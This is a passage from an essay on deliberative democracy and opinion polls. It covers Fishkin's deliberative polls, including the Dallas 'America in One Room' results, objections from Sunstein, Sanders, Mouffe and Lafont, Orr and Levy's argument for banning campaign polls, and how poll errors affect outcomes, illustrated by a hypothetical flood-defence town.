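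Jürgen Habermas wrote that only "the force of the better argument" should move people in such a discussion. Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, takes this to mean that discussion makes a decision legitimate only so far as it responds to the quality of the reasons rather than to coercion, deception or pure self-interest. A landowner wins by the better argument if he persuades a meeting by pointing out that the channel would flood the school, but not if he hints that he might evict his tenants.

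Habermas thinks democracy works on two tracks rather than through one deliberative meeting of the whole country, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On the first, people talk informally in cafés, associations and newspapers, where they discover problems and try out arguments. On the second, parliaments, courts and agencies then make binding decisions and have to justify them to the public. An issue poll carries information from the first track to the second, but not the arguments people made.

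John Rawls added a demand that reasonable citizens propose rules for their society only on grounds that other reasonable citizens could accept. A resident who believes that God forbids anyone to divert a river may be sincere, but she can't expect neighbours of other faiths to accept that as a reason against the channel. She could instead argue that the channel would ruin good farmland.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a difficulty for this demand. If the resident holds back her real reason, she has to live in a town that falls short of her standards, and it isn't clear why this imposes less on her than her reason would have imposed on her neighbours. Perhaps only complete agreement would avoid imposing on anyone, and no large town will reach that. Some deliberative theorists reply that a weaker agreement is enough. For example, residents might agree that safety, cost and the view from the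 riverside all matter, and disagree only about how much. That seems achievable for flood defences, though probably not for every question that divides a country.

### Preferences that come out of discussion

Deliberative theorists reject treating preferences as fixed in any of the three senses. They think people often work out what they want by having to explain it to others, so preferences don't all form before the procedure begins. They want discussion to be able to change preferences. And they think the reasons behind a preference matter, because other people will have to live with the result. In a passage that Lafont quotes, Cohen writes that collective decisions should reflect the reasoning of the people subject to them, and not only their "preferences, interests, and choices".

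In a discussion, someone might ask the riverside families why they had stopped wanting to move. If they answered that nobody would ever pay for it, people on the hill might say they would pay. Elster couldn't define an autonomous preference, but discussion can roughly test for one without a definition, by showing whether people still hold a preference after others have questioned it. A resident who wanted the wall and still wants it after hearing the case for the channel has a considered preference for it.

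The town still has to count votes, but only after the discussion. May's theorem and the other results about voting rules then apply to the preferences people hold at that point.

### Legitimacy or better decisions

Some deliberative theorists value discussion because it makes decisions legitimate, and others because it makes them better. Lafont thinks it can do both. Well-informed, open-minded people are more likely to choose well, and the losers can more easily accept a decision that the winners have justified to them.

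The two aims can conflict. A small group meeting in private may reason better than a whole town arguing in public. Lafont discusses a proposal by the philosopher Philip Pettit to leave contested questions, such as criminal sentencing and drug laws, to forums insulated from public pressure. Someone who mainly wants better decisions may welcome the idea, but those who think citizens owe one another a justification will ask how a criminal sentence becomes legitimate if the public never heard the argument for it.

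James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, argues that political equality, deliberation and mass participation conflict, so that achieving any two tends to undermine the third. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote, but most voters will have thought little about the question. An open meeting combines participation with discussion but mainly attracts people who have the time and interest. Fishkin chooses to have a random sample meet to discuss the question. Everyone then has an equal chance of taking part and the participants can think the question through, but nearly everyone is left out.

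### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin complains that ordinary polls mostly record people's impressions of headlines and sound bites. He doesn't blame the respondents because, like Downs's rationally ignorant voters, they have little reason to study a policy closely. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call such opinions "raw" because their holders haven't had to justify them to anyone or examine them critically. A considered opinion is one that a person holds after such justification and scrutiny.

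A deliberative poll measures both kinds of opinion in the same people. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. Pollsters draw a random sample, balanced so that it resembles the population.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a questionnaire before seeing any material. At this stage it is an ordinary issue poll.
3. The participants receive a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views has checked it for balance and accuracy.
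4. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. A moderator makes sure that each group considers both sides and keeps his own views to himself.
5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
6. The participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.
7. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions. If its opinions stay the same, events in the news probably don't explain the participants' changes.

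Participants in a deliberative poll answer confidentially and never vote by a show of hands, so it is easier for them to disagree with the rest of the group. They also don't try to agree on a recommendation. In a citizens' jury, by contrast, up to about two dozen people try to reach a consensus. A citizens' assembly produces a recommendation, as in British Columbia, where about 160 people met over successive weekends to write one.

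Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments that tested the parts of the procedure separately. People who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that posting the briefing to people's homes would be much cheaper but less effective. Discussion therefore seems to matter, perhaps because it is harder to ignore an argument when the person making it is sitting across the table.

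### America in One Room

Fishkin's team held its best-known deliberative poll, "America in One Room", in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. The organisers brought together 526 registered voters, of whom 523 completed the weekend, and surveyed a control group of 844. The participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

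Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that divided Republicans and Democrats sharply. On each of these, at least 15% of one party began at 0 and at least 15% of the other at 10, and most of the members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extremes. These were some of the largest changes in support:

| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
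| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Give every newborn a government bond to use at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
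| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group's opinions hardly changed. Among the participants, the average positions of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Participants who had begun at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26. Anyone who starts at an extreme can only move in that direction, but these participants moved significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes.

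The parties sometimes moved closer together without meeting in the middle. Members of both became more favourable to the trade agreement and more hostile to the bonds for newborns. On immigration, most of the change was among Republicans. Opinions shifted to the right on economic questions, whereas a shift to the left on everything might have raised the suspicion that the organisers had steered the discussion. Democrats became worried about what some of their party's plans would cost, and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different living costs.

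The participants also came to dislike their opponents less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Both ratings remained low, but the control group showed no comparable change.

### What lasted

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups through the 2020 election. Ten months after the weekend, the participants' policy opinions had largely returned to their starting points, and no lasting effect remained when they were compared with the control group.

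After a deliberative poll, people go home to their usual friends and news sources, and they forget the arguments. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't defeat the poll's purpose, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of using the second questionnaire to advise a government, but it gives less support to the hope that such events will make a whole society more thoughtful.

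More surprisingly, when asked in October 2020 how they intended to vote, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8 points, close to the national result. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. That last difference wasn't there at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned this later.

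The weekend may well have changed some votes, but the 28-point lead is a poor measure of how many. The researchers built a model that predicted people's votes from what they had said before the weekend, including their feelings about the two candidates. It was accurate for most participants and erred mainly on those with moderately left-leaning views, who supported Biden more than it predicted. Some of the lead may therefore have come from differences between the groups that existed before the weekend. The researchers could trace a much smaller effect to changes of opinion during the weekend, which raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and by about 6 among people with moderately left-leaning views. The later surveys also missed some people. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, an election follow-up reached 463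 of the participants and 710 of the control group.

### Discussion and majority cycles

Discussion may also help aggregative theorists with majority cycles, which can't occur if everyone's preferences fit along the same line. For this to hold, people only have to agree on what the issue is, even if they disagree about what to do.

Suppose that 99 residents are divided as follows before a discussion.

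| Number of residents | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Wall, channel, relocation | Wall, channel, relocation |
| 33 | Channel, relocation, wall | Channel, relocation, wall |
| 33 | Relocation, wall, channel | Relocation, channel, wall |

Before the discussion, the wall beats the channel by 66 to 33, the channel beats relocation by 66 to 33, and relocation beats the wall by 66 to 33. During the discussion, the residents come to see the choice as being about how much to interfere with the river. Relocation leaves it alone, the wall confines it, and the channel is in between, so the supporters of relocation now prefer the channel to the wall. Nobody's first choice has changed, but the cycle has gone, and the channel beats each of the other schemes by 66 to 33.

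In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in data from deliberative polls. For each group, they found the left-to-right ordering of the options that fitted the most people's rankings, and calculated the share of the group it fitted. In the example, that share rises from two-thirds to everyone. In the real polls, it tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best didn't generally increase, so it doesn't explain the rise. Cycles become less likely as the share rises, so a group can benefit even if the ordering doesn't fit everyone.

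This gives an aggregative theorist a reason to want discussion before a vote even if she doesn't care about anyone's reasons. But if Mackie is right that cycles are rare among real voters, discussion mostly solves a problem that few electorates have. It also doesn't correct the faults of plurality rule, under which the 99 residents would still produce a three-way tie.

Deliberative polls may help her more with the choice between earlier and later preferences. She could count the preferences people have after hearing both sides in fair conditions. That standard applies to the conditions in which people form preferences, so officials needn't judge whether any particular person's reasons are good enough. But she would have to give up the idea that preferences count however people formed them. She would also have to explain why people's opinions at the end of a weekend in Dallas count for more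 than their opinions ten months later.

### Like-minded groups

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to move members of a group further in the direction they were already leaning, which he calls the "law of group polarization". If most people in a room favour a proposal, they will hear more arguments for it than against it. They also compare themselves with one another, and those who want approval move towards the view that seems popular.

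Fishkin and colleagues designed their procedure to weaken both causes. Random assignment mixes the groups, the briefing supplies arguments a group might not think of, and confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. The results from Dallas suggest that this works, since under Sunstein's law the parties should have moved apart.

But this reply covers only the deliberative poll. Fishkin and colleagues accept that Sunstein's argument applies most clearly to everyday political talk, which is mostly between people who already agree. A deliberative theorist who tells the flood town to talk more should therefore care who talks to whom. If the riverside families meet in one pub and the taxpayers on the hill in another, a month of discussion could leave the town more divided than it was when the newspaper polled it.

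### Unequal voices

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion favors people who are already advantaged. Calm, general arguments tend to persuade, and educated people have more practice making them. Research on American juries had found that men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to become forepersons. Sanders thought that people should also be able to contribute testimony about their own lives, without having to present it as an argument for the common good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the related point that people who argue well and are keen to take part will always have more influence on a discussion than others.

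Cohen concedes part of this. In a passage in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he says that in his ideal procedure, as in Habermas's, "inequalities in power are stipulated away". Such an ideal helps explain what is wrong with a meeting that the landowner dominates, but doesn't prevent him from dominating it.

Moderators can help by inviting quiet people to speak, and the sampling brings in people who would never attend a public meeting. In Dallas, some participants had relatives or friends who were undocumented immigrants, and their experiences became part of the discussion, which is close to the testimony Sanders wanted.

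It is harder to say whether this is enough. In the follow-up study, the effects on voting were concentrated among people without a college degree. Fishkin and colleagues see this as a sign that deliberation engages people whom politics usually leaves out. Sanders could answer that less educated people may have changed most because they deferred to more confident speakers. Participants' stronger belief that their own opinions were worth hearing counts somewhat against this reading. Recordings showing who spoke and whose arguments others took up would be better evidence than a questionnaire.

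### Lasting conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe objected to consensus as a goal. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that politics always involves conflicts that no argument can resolve, and that an apparent consensus usually reflects the power of one side. She wanted democracies to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over policy but accept each other's right to do so.

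This is a good objection to a theory on which no decision is legitimate until everyone agrees. It is weaker against Cohen's theory, in which people vote if they can't agree, and weaker still against the deliberative poll, which doesn't require agreement. After the weekend in Dallas, 48% of Republicans still wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and 80% of Democrats opposed repeal. Yet each side thought somewhat better of the other, which looks rather like what Mouffe hoped for.

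Her suspicion about power is a stronger objection to the choice of questions. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in a deliberative poll give considered answers, but only about options that someone else has selected. Bourdieu's complaint about who picks the questions therefore applies to deliberative polls too. Revel and Pénigaud suggest that language models could help by summarising what many people write in their own words, though they warn that nobody can easily check how a model has weighed the contributions.

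### Citizens who did not take part

Lafont quotes Fishkin as saying that a deliberative poll "has a recommending force", because it shows what the public would conclude if it were better informed and had a chance to think. Some theorists would go further and let random samples make binding decisions.

Lafont thinks such proposals depend on two claims that can't both be true at the same time. One is that the sample mirrors the people, and the other is that discussion filters out their ill-considered opinions. The participants think as the public does when they arrive, but they no longer do after the discussion. She gives the example of Leicester in England, where a citizens' jury recommended one plan for the city's hospitals and 150,000 people signed a petition for another. The jurors may have known more, but it is hard to see how they could have spoken for the people who signed.

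A defender could say that the sample should decide because it reasons well. Lafont answers that it would then be a coincidence if a sample of ordinary citizens were always the best choice. A panel of experts might reason better, and so might a sample that included some foreigners or excluded residents with a stake in the result. The defender could also say that citizens should trust the participants because the participants are like them. But if 60% of the sample end up favouring the wall and 40% the channel, a resident who didn't take part can't tell which group she would have joined. She may sensibly trust a charity because it shares her aims, but she has no such reason to trust the majority of a random sample.

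Lafont then supposes, for the sake of argument, that deliberative polls had proved perfectly reliable at predicting what the whole town would decide after equally good discussion, and that the voters had authorised them in a referendum. If discussion is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, the town may as well let the sample deliberate and decide for everyone. Lafont objects that residents would be "dominated by their better selves but dominated nonetheless," because they would have to obey decisions without knowing the reasons for them. Over the years, the town's policies would also have less and less to do with what its people thought.

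This is a powerful argument against giving a sample the last word, but part of it applies to elected councils too. Most residents don't follow council debates, and councillors change their minds after hearing evidence that voters haven't heard. Voters choose their councillors and can remove them, whereas nobody chose the sample. That explains why a council has more authority, but not why residents should feel less estranged from its decisions when they haven't heard the reasons for them. The public seems to share some of Lafont's caution. She cites an experiment by Saskia Goldberg in which people wanted deliberative forums to have only minimal and clearly limited authority.

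One way to meet her objection would be to include many more people. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups before a presidential election. Revel and Pénigaud report that in 2025 Fishkin's team was trying to use AI to extend deliberative polling to a much wider public. If this worked, fewer citizens would have to take other people's considered opinions on trust, although those who declined to take part still would.

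Lafont's argument has little force against publishing a deliberative poll as advice, and she thinks citizens could use such polls to increase their own political influence. How useful the advice is to them depends on what the newspaper prints. If it reports only that support for the wall fell from 55% to 40% over a weekend, readers can defer to the participants or ignore them. If it also reports that many participants changed their minds when the engineers explained how the wall would push floodwater into the next village, readers can judge that argument for themselves.

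## Voting-intention polls and the quality of campaign debate

In the newspaper's first flood poll, each resident named a scheme without explaining the choice, and the newspaper printed three percentages. Most polls published during election campaigns are like this. Orr and Levy, two legal scholars in Australia, have made the fullest deliberative case against them. They object to the stream of voting-intention polls that newspapers and broadcasters publish between the calling of an election and the vote, though not to polling in general.

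### Four complaints about polls

Orr and Levy collect four complaints from critics of polling:

- Polls lack substance. They offer percentages without arguments or alternatives, and too many of them turn a campaign into a horse race. Orr and Levy compare this to sports broadcasts full of betting odds, which make viewers think less about how well the teams play and more about who will win.
- Polls feed back on votes. Some people join the leader, some help the underdog and some vote strategically. A strategic voter plots how to beat the other side, whereas a deliberative voter talks to it, hoping to persuade or be persuaded.
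- Polls draw representatives away from the independent judgement that Burke wanted from them. The political theorist Simone Chambers, whom Orr and Levy quote, says that politicians use polls to find the voter in the middle and then tailor their message to that voter.
- Polls are open to manipulation. Politicians, lobbyists and campaigning journalists cite a poll when it suits them and discredit it when it doesn't. Orr and Levy saw a good deal of this in Australia between 2010 and 2015, when parties removed three of their own prime ministers.

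The complaints about representatives and manipulation apply at least as much between elections as during them, so they don't justify a special rule for campaigns. The case for such a rule depends mostly on the complaint about substance and partly on the one about votes.

### Why a campaign is different

Orr and Levy think polls are useful between elections. An issue poll shows politicians and citizens how opinion is distributed, and a pressure group can use one to draw attention to a neglected problem. A resident who learns that many neighbours want relocation may soften her support for the wall, which Orr and Levy regard as moderation rather than surrender. Even a voting-intention poll can prompt a government to reconsider, because the government still has time to change its policies.

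They think this changes once an election begins, and their argument then has four premises:

1. A campaign should be a time when citizens concentrate on policies and on the competence of the candidates.
2. A constant flow of voting-intention polls moves attention from those questions to who is winning.
3. The parties have settled their programmes by then, so the polls can no longer improve them.
4. Free speech is valuable largely because it serves informed public discussion, so it doesn't automatically defeat a rule that improves the discussion.

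Orr and Levy conclude that a legislature may forbid the publication of voting-intention polls, but not issue polls, for the whole campaign. A ban covering only the last few days is much more common and restricts speech less, yet they rightly find it harder to justify. If the harm comes from weeks of horse-race coverage, most of it has happened before a short ban begins, and the ban provides little more than a pause before the vote. A short ban makes more sense as protection against a misleading poll that appears too late for anyone to check.

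Parties sometimes change their programmes during a campaign, so the premise that programmes are settled is too strong. In Britain's 2017 campaign, the Conservatives changed their plan for funding social care four days after publishing it. An issue poll can show a party that a pledge is unpopular, but a fall in its overall support in voting-intention polls is probably a stronger reason to change the pledge.

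### Harm without changed votes

Orr and Levy still worry about polls despite evidence that bandwagon and underdog effects cancel out. They call the effect of polls on votes "somewhat beside the point", because a deliberative theorist cares about how people discuss a decision as well as what they decide. Suppose the wall would win the flood vote by the same margin with or without polls. If residents spent the month before the vote arguing about drainage rather than discussing who was ahead, the losers would at least have heard why their neighbours disagreed.

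The political scientist Susan Herbst, quoted by Orr and Levy, suggests that polls may make political conversation seem superfluous by giving "the illusion that the public has already spoken". A resident who reads that 60% of the town wants the wall may feel that the argument is over, although nobody in the 60% has answered her objection. Orr and Levy describe a "hall of mirrors" in which everyone considers how everyone else is leaning but not why.

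On the deliberative theory, polls could do harm without changing any votes. But Orr and Levy have to show that polls make discussion worse, which is no easier than showing that they change votes. Herbst's illusion seems most likely when one side is far ahead. But a close poll might start arguments, and in Bauer and Haret's model even a clear deficit prompts the losing side to speak up.

### Capricious influences

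Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote*, explain why voters might respond to polls for poor reasons. They imagine a man who would be $12,000 better off under one candidate and has a one in 12,000 chance of deciding the election. Voting for that candidate is worth only a dollar to him, so a small satisfaction, such as being on the winning side, can outweigh it. People may also vote from whim or prejudice, since nobody will ask them to account for a secret ballot. Brennan and Pettit want electoral institutions to filter out such "capricious influences".

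Ivanković, in Justice Everywhere, uses this phrase to criticize pre-election polls. Brennan and Pettit themselves mention polls only in passing, noting that parties hope polls will create a bandwagon, just as they recruit sports stars and like candidates whose names come early in the alphabet. Their remedy is to relax the secrecy of the ballot, so that voters might have to defend their choices to friends and colleagues.

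Their standard, whether a voter could defend her vote to people who don't share her private interests, is still useful for judging responses to polls. "I chose the wall because it was winning" is a poor defence, but a voter could reasonably say, "I wanted to move the houses, but that had no chance, and the channel is safer than the wall." Strategic voting can therefore meet the standard, and Orr and Levy are too quick to contrast it with deliberation.

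Open voting might even make polls more dangerous, because a timid voter could learn from them which choice would bring the least trouble. But Brennan and Pettit expect that most people in a diverse society know others whose views differ so much that no vote would please them all. This is less true in a small town than in a city.

### Whether polls crowd out policy

Campaign coverage neglects policy. In The Desk's *Viewpoint*, the political scientist Michael Traugott cites a study of five major American newspapers during the 2016 presidential campaign. The horse race took up 43% of Hillary Clinton's coverage and her policy positions 9%. For Donald Trump, the figures were 42% and 12%. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a review of types of media bias, cites research by Thomas Patterson that found similar proportions in 2016 and little change in 2020.

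The number of national election-year polls with live interviewers also rose, from 17 in 1952 to 308 in 2016, according to Traugott, who reports that news organisations' use of phrases such as "polls show" has doubled since 2000. Meanwhile, coverage of policy has declined since the 1970s.

These trends don't show that polls caused the decline. Editors who want stories about the race have a reason to commission polls, so the influence may run the other way. Readers' tastes could explain both trends. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* mentions a Portuguese study in which readers engaged more with election stories framed as a contest. The type of broadcaster seems to matter too. The book *Reporting Elections*, cited in ArtsJournal's *Study*, found that television viewers tend to see more about policy in countries with public service broadcasters.

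Journalists can also neglect policy when they have no poll to report. *Framing the Fray* (2023) compared campaign speeches in India with the news articles about them. About 32% of the headlines presented the speech as a conflict, and only 1.1% mentioned a policy issue. When a speech covered farmers' problems, only about 30% of the articles about it mentioned those problems. If an embargo removed polls from the news, attacks and insults might fill the space as easily as policy would.

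Polls may more specifically affect which options journalists cover. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites evidence that reporters who treat an election as a contest tend to leave out candidates they don't consider real competitors, and a poll is an obvious way to decide who is a real competitor. If the newspaper in the flood town stopped interviewing supporters of relocation because the option was polling at 28%, voters would hear fewer arguments for it, whether or not anyone changed their vote.

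### Whether people learn less

The broadest evidence on learning is a meta-analysis, *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021), which combines 54 findings from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents. Coverage of politicians' tactics and their standing in the polls reduced knowledge of political substance by 0.31 standard deviations and increased cynicism by 0.32. If knowledge scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people who didn't see such coverage knew more than the average person who did. The analysis found no evidence that this coverage reduced participation. *A mixed report* (2012) describes two experiments with 451 people aged 18 to 25. All kinds of news encouraged the less knowledgeable ones to take part, but news about strategy also made them more cynical.

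This effect is large enough to take seriously, but the meta-analysis doesn't separate polls from other coverage of tactics. For example, a story claiming that a councillor supports the wall only to please a builder could make readers cynical without reporting any poll figures.

Zhao and Bleske (1998), in *Horse-race polls and audience issue learning*, found that people who saw or followed more horse-race polls knew more about the issues, the opposite of what critics expect. This was true in a controlled experiment, a statewide survey and a survey of people in three counties, who were questioned twice, all during the 1992 American presidential election. In the surveys, people who followed polls also followed other election coverage more closely. Zhao and Bleske suggest that polls attract people to a campaign as a league table might attract them to a sport. The surveys may only show that people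 interested in politics both read polls and know about policy, so the experiment is the better evidence.

Even if polls attract people to the news, what they learn may depend on where they get it. Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries*, found that people who used traditional news media, especially public broadcasters, tended to know more about politics. People who got their news from social media and messaging apps tended to know less and to hold more false beliefs. A poll that leads a voter to a newspaper's guide to the flood schemes may therefore do more good than one she sees in a group chat.

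The largest test that separates polls from other coverage comes from the randomised campaign simulations of Roy and colleagues, who counted how many links to information about the parties each person opened. Across all ten experiments and 21,721 people, those who saw a poll opened 0.30 fewer links on average, or about three fewer for every ten people. They also spent less time gathering information. The individual results vary a good deal:

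| Experiment | Change in links opened | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada 2014 | −0.84 | −1.74 to 0.06 |
| Australia 2016 | −0.55 | −1.06 to −0.04 |
| Canada 2016 | −0.45 | −0.92 to 0.02 |
| England 2016 | −0.58 | −0.99 to −0.17 |
| New Zealand 2016 | −0.84 | −1.35 to −0.33 |
| Canada 2017 | −0.21 | −0.70 to 0.28 |
| Argentina 2018 | −0.23 | −0.58 to 0.12 |
| United States, May 2018 | 0.05 | −0.30 to 0.40 |
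| United States, November 2018 | 0.09 | −0.26 to 0.44 |
| Canada 2020 | 0.02 | −0.57 to 0.61 |

The effect comes almost entirely from the experiments of 2014 to 2016. The researchers list a display for the comparison group only in the later experiments. If the comparison group saw nothing in the earlier ones, the interruption of looking at a graph may have caused some of the drop. But the earlier experiments also showed large or small leads that the researchers had chosen, while the later ones showed the actual gap between the parties, so the cause is uncertain.

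Seeing a poll also reduced interest in the fourth-placed party by 0.10 links, about twice the reduction for the leader (0.05). *An experimental analysis of the impact of campaign polls* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2015), an online experiment, likewise found that candidates of trailing parties got less attention, depending on the size of the lead. People who looked up less information were more likely to vote for the front-runner. This supports the worry that polls narrow the options people consider, though the effect is small.

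Everyone in a simulated campaign has already agreed to take part, so these experiments can't show whether polls draw people to politics. Zhao and Bleske could therefore be right about real campaigns even if a poll slightly reduces how much people read once they are paying attention. Polls may make voters less informed, but this is unproven.

### Withholding facts from voters

According to Orr and Levy, Thomas Petersen, a former president of the World Association for Public Opinion Research, argues that critics of polls are inconsistent when they want voters to decide rationally on the basis of facts but would forbid newspapers to publish some of those facts. Orr and Levy reply that he assumes both that all information is good, however tangential, and that people need only a supply of it to deliberate well.

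Petersen seems to assume that voters will use the facts sensibly, whereas the voters studied in *Does Providing Polling Information Affect Citizens' Engagement and Vote Choices?* overreacted to narrow leads. Journalists don't always help, and in an industry survey of about 60 countries cited by Orr and Levy, only 31% of pollsters thought that journalists had at least a fair grasp of polling. But voters who misread a poll need a clearer report of it, with the margin of error, more than they need protection from it.

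Orr and Levy's answer shows that polls may not help, which is a weak reason to ban them. Newspapers print plenty of tangential information, such as horoscopes, and few people think a legislature should ban it during campaigns. Orr and Levy's case for treating polls differently depends on their premise that polls take attention away from policy. If that premise is false, Petersen's charge of inconsistency is largely fair.

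### Imagining what the neighbours would say

The flood town's 40,000 voters can't all talk to one another, and a country's voters certainly can't. In *Democratic Deliberation Within*, Robert Goodin proposes that much of deliberation take place in each person's head, where other citizens can be "imaginatively present" even if she never meets them. In his book *Reflective Democracy*, he suggests that she think of people she has heard or read about and ask herself what they would say about a proposal.

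Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found some support for this idea in a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors changed their attitudes more while they were receiving information and reflecting on it privately than during the formal discussion. This conflicts with the experiments Fishkin cites, in which information alone changed opinions little or not at all. However, the jurors knew that a discussion was coming and may have reflected harder because they expected to defend their views.

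If Goodin is right, polls can help people deliberate by showing them whom to imagine. A resident on the hill who reads that 28% of the town favours relocation learns that about 11,000 of her neighbours want it. If the newspaper adds that most of them live by the river, she can begin to guess their reasons. Orr and Levy use Goodin's idea to defend issue polls, and it also supports their distinction. Learning that 38% of voters support a party wouldn't help her much, because she couldn't tell which of its policies they liked.

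The distinction between voting-intention polls and issue polls does not hold in a referendum. When pollsters in the flood town ask people how they will vote, the answers are also opinions about a policy. If legislators banned such polls during the campaign, residents would lose this information about what their neighbours want just when they had to decide. If legislators allowed them as issue polls, the newspaper could report every day which scheme was ahead.

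### False majorities and rumour

Without polls, people still form beliefs about what the majority wants. If the wall's supporters put up most of the posters, the riverside families may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone else wants to move, and keep quiet. Orr and Levy accept that polls can correct journalists who misrepresent the public mood. They also cite the sociologists Kurt Lang and Gladys Engel Lang, who warn that a poll can discourage people by showing them that they are in the minority. The effect presumably depends on what people expected. A figure of 28% would encourage a family that expected 5% and discourage one that expected half the town to agree.

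An embargo would leave such mistakes uncorrected, and parties could still conduct private polls. Orr and Levy recognise that insiders would leak the results selectively, and they would also forbid newspapers to publish leaks. But a columnist could still write that the wall's supporters seemed confident, and reporters could compare crowds or quote betting odds. Orr and Levy themselves consider polls much more reliable evidence of public opinion than letters to the editor or the online and text-message votes that anyone can join. An embargo could therefore make horse-race coverage less accurate without ending it.

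Their case for a campaign-long embargo depends on policy coverage increasing when the polls disappear. None of these studies compares campaigns with and without an embargo. Researchers could make that comparison in a country that has lengthened or shortened its ban, by counting policy stories before and after the change. For now, the deliberative argument is a better reason for editors to change how they use polls than for legislators to ban them. The flood town's newspaper could ask the same 1,000 residents why they chose the wall, the channel or relocation, and print their reasons beside the percentages.

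## False and manipulated polls: how much accuracy each theory needs

Printing residents' reasons beside the percentages does less good if the percentages are wrong. A poll can be wrong because the sample was unlucky, some kinds of people are harder to reach, or somebody tampered with it. The harm depends on what readers use the figures for.

### A false poll among 100 voters

In the original 100-voter example, A is the first choice of 40 people, B of 35 and C of 25. Suppose the newspaper prints a poll with B and C swapped, showing A on 40%, C on 35% and B on 25%. B's supporters now believe B is last. They prefer C to A, so they vote for C.

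| What voters read | How they vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| No poll | A 40, B 35, C 25 | A |
| An accurate poll | B 60, A 40 | B |
| The false poll | C 60, A 40 | C |

C wins, although B would beat C by 75 to 25. An aggregative theorist can call this a harm even if she treats preferences as fixed, because the voters' rankings haven't changed and the result fits them worse than it would have with an accurate poll. The result is still better by their rankings than A's victory without a poll, since 60 of the 100 voters prefer C to A.

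The newspaper reported that C was ahead of B, and C then finishes far ahead of B, so B's supporters may conclude that they were right to give up. Here an honest count makes a false poll look accurate, whereas Ivanković suggested that polls can help to reveal a dishonest count.

The poll did its damage by reversing the order of B and C. A poll with A on 45%, B on 40% and C on 15% would understate C's support by 10 points, but C's supporters would still make the same sensible switch to B. With true support of 35% for B and 25% for C, as in this example, a random sample of 1,000 would reverse the order by chance about once in 50,000 polls. If true support were 31% and 29%, it would do so about once in five. So the aggregative theorist needs the most accuracy when second and third place are close, which is also when a sample is most likely to get their order wrong.

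She needs more accuracy from an issue poll that the council intends to follow than from an election poll. Voters who read a false election poll can still cast their own votes, and some will ignore the poll. If the town divides 52 to 48 over the wall and an issue poll understates the majority by 3 points, the council does what the minority wants.

### How wrong polls are

Recent election polls have varied in accuracy. Before Canada's federal election of April 2025, the final polling averages had the Liberals roughly 3 or 4 points ahead, and they won the popular vote by about 2.5. In New Jersey's election for governor that November, most late polls gave the Democrat Mikie Sherrill a single-digit lead, but she won by about 14 points.

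FiveThirtyEight combined many firms' polls to forecast each state's result in the 2020 American presidential election. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025) reports that the typical error in these forecasts was 5 points on the gap between the two main parties, and that on average they overstated the Democrats' position by 4 points. If the errors had been independent from state to state, they would have largely cancelled out in that average. On these rounded figures, about two-thirds of the squared error came from a lean that the states had in common.

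Non-response is a likely source of such a lean. The Pew Research Center's telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% by 2018, according to Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024). A low response rate doesn't skew a poll if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but it magnifies the effect of small differences in willingness to answer. Suppose an electorate is evenly split, and 6% of one side's supporters answer but only 5.4% of the other's do. The poll will show a lead of about 5 points. With response rates of 36% and 35.4%, the lead would be less than 1 point.

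Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, education and so on. Weighting fails if supporters of one side are less willing to talk to pollsters than other people of the same age and education.

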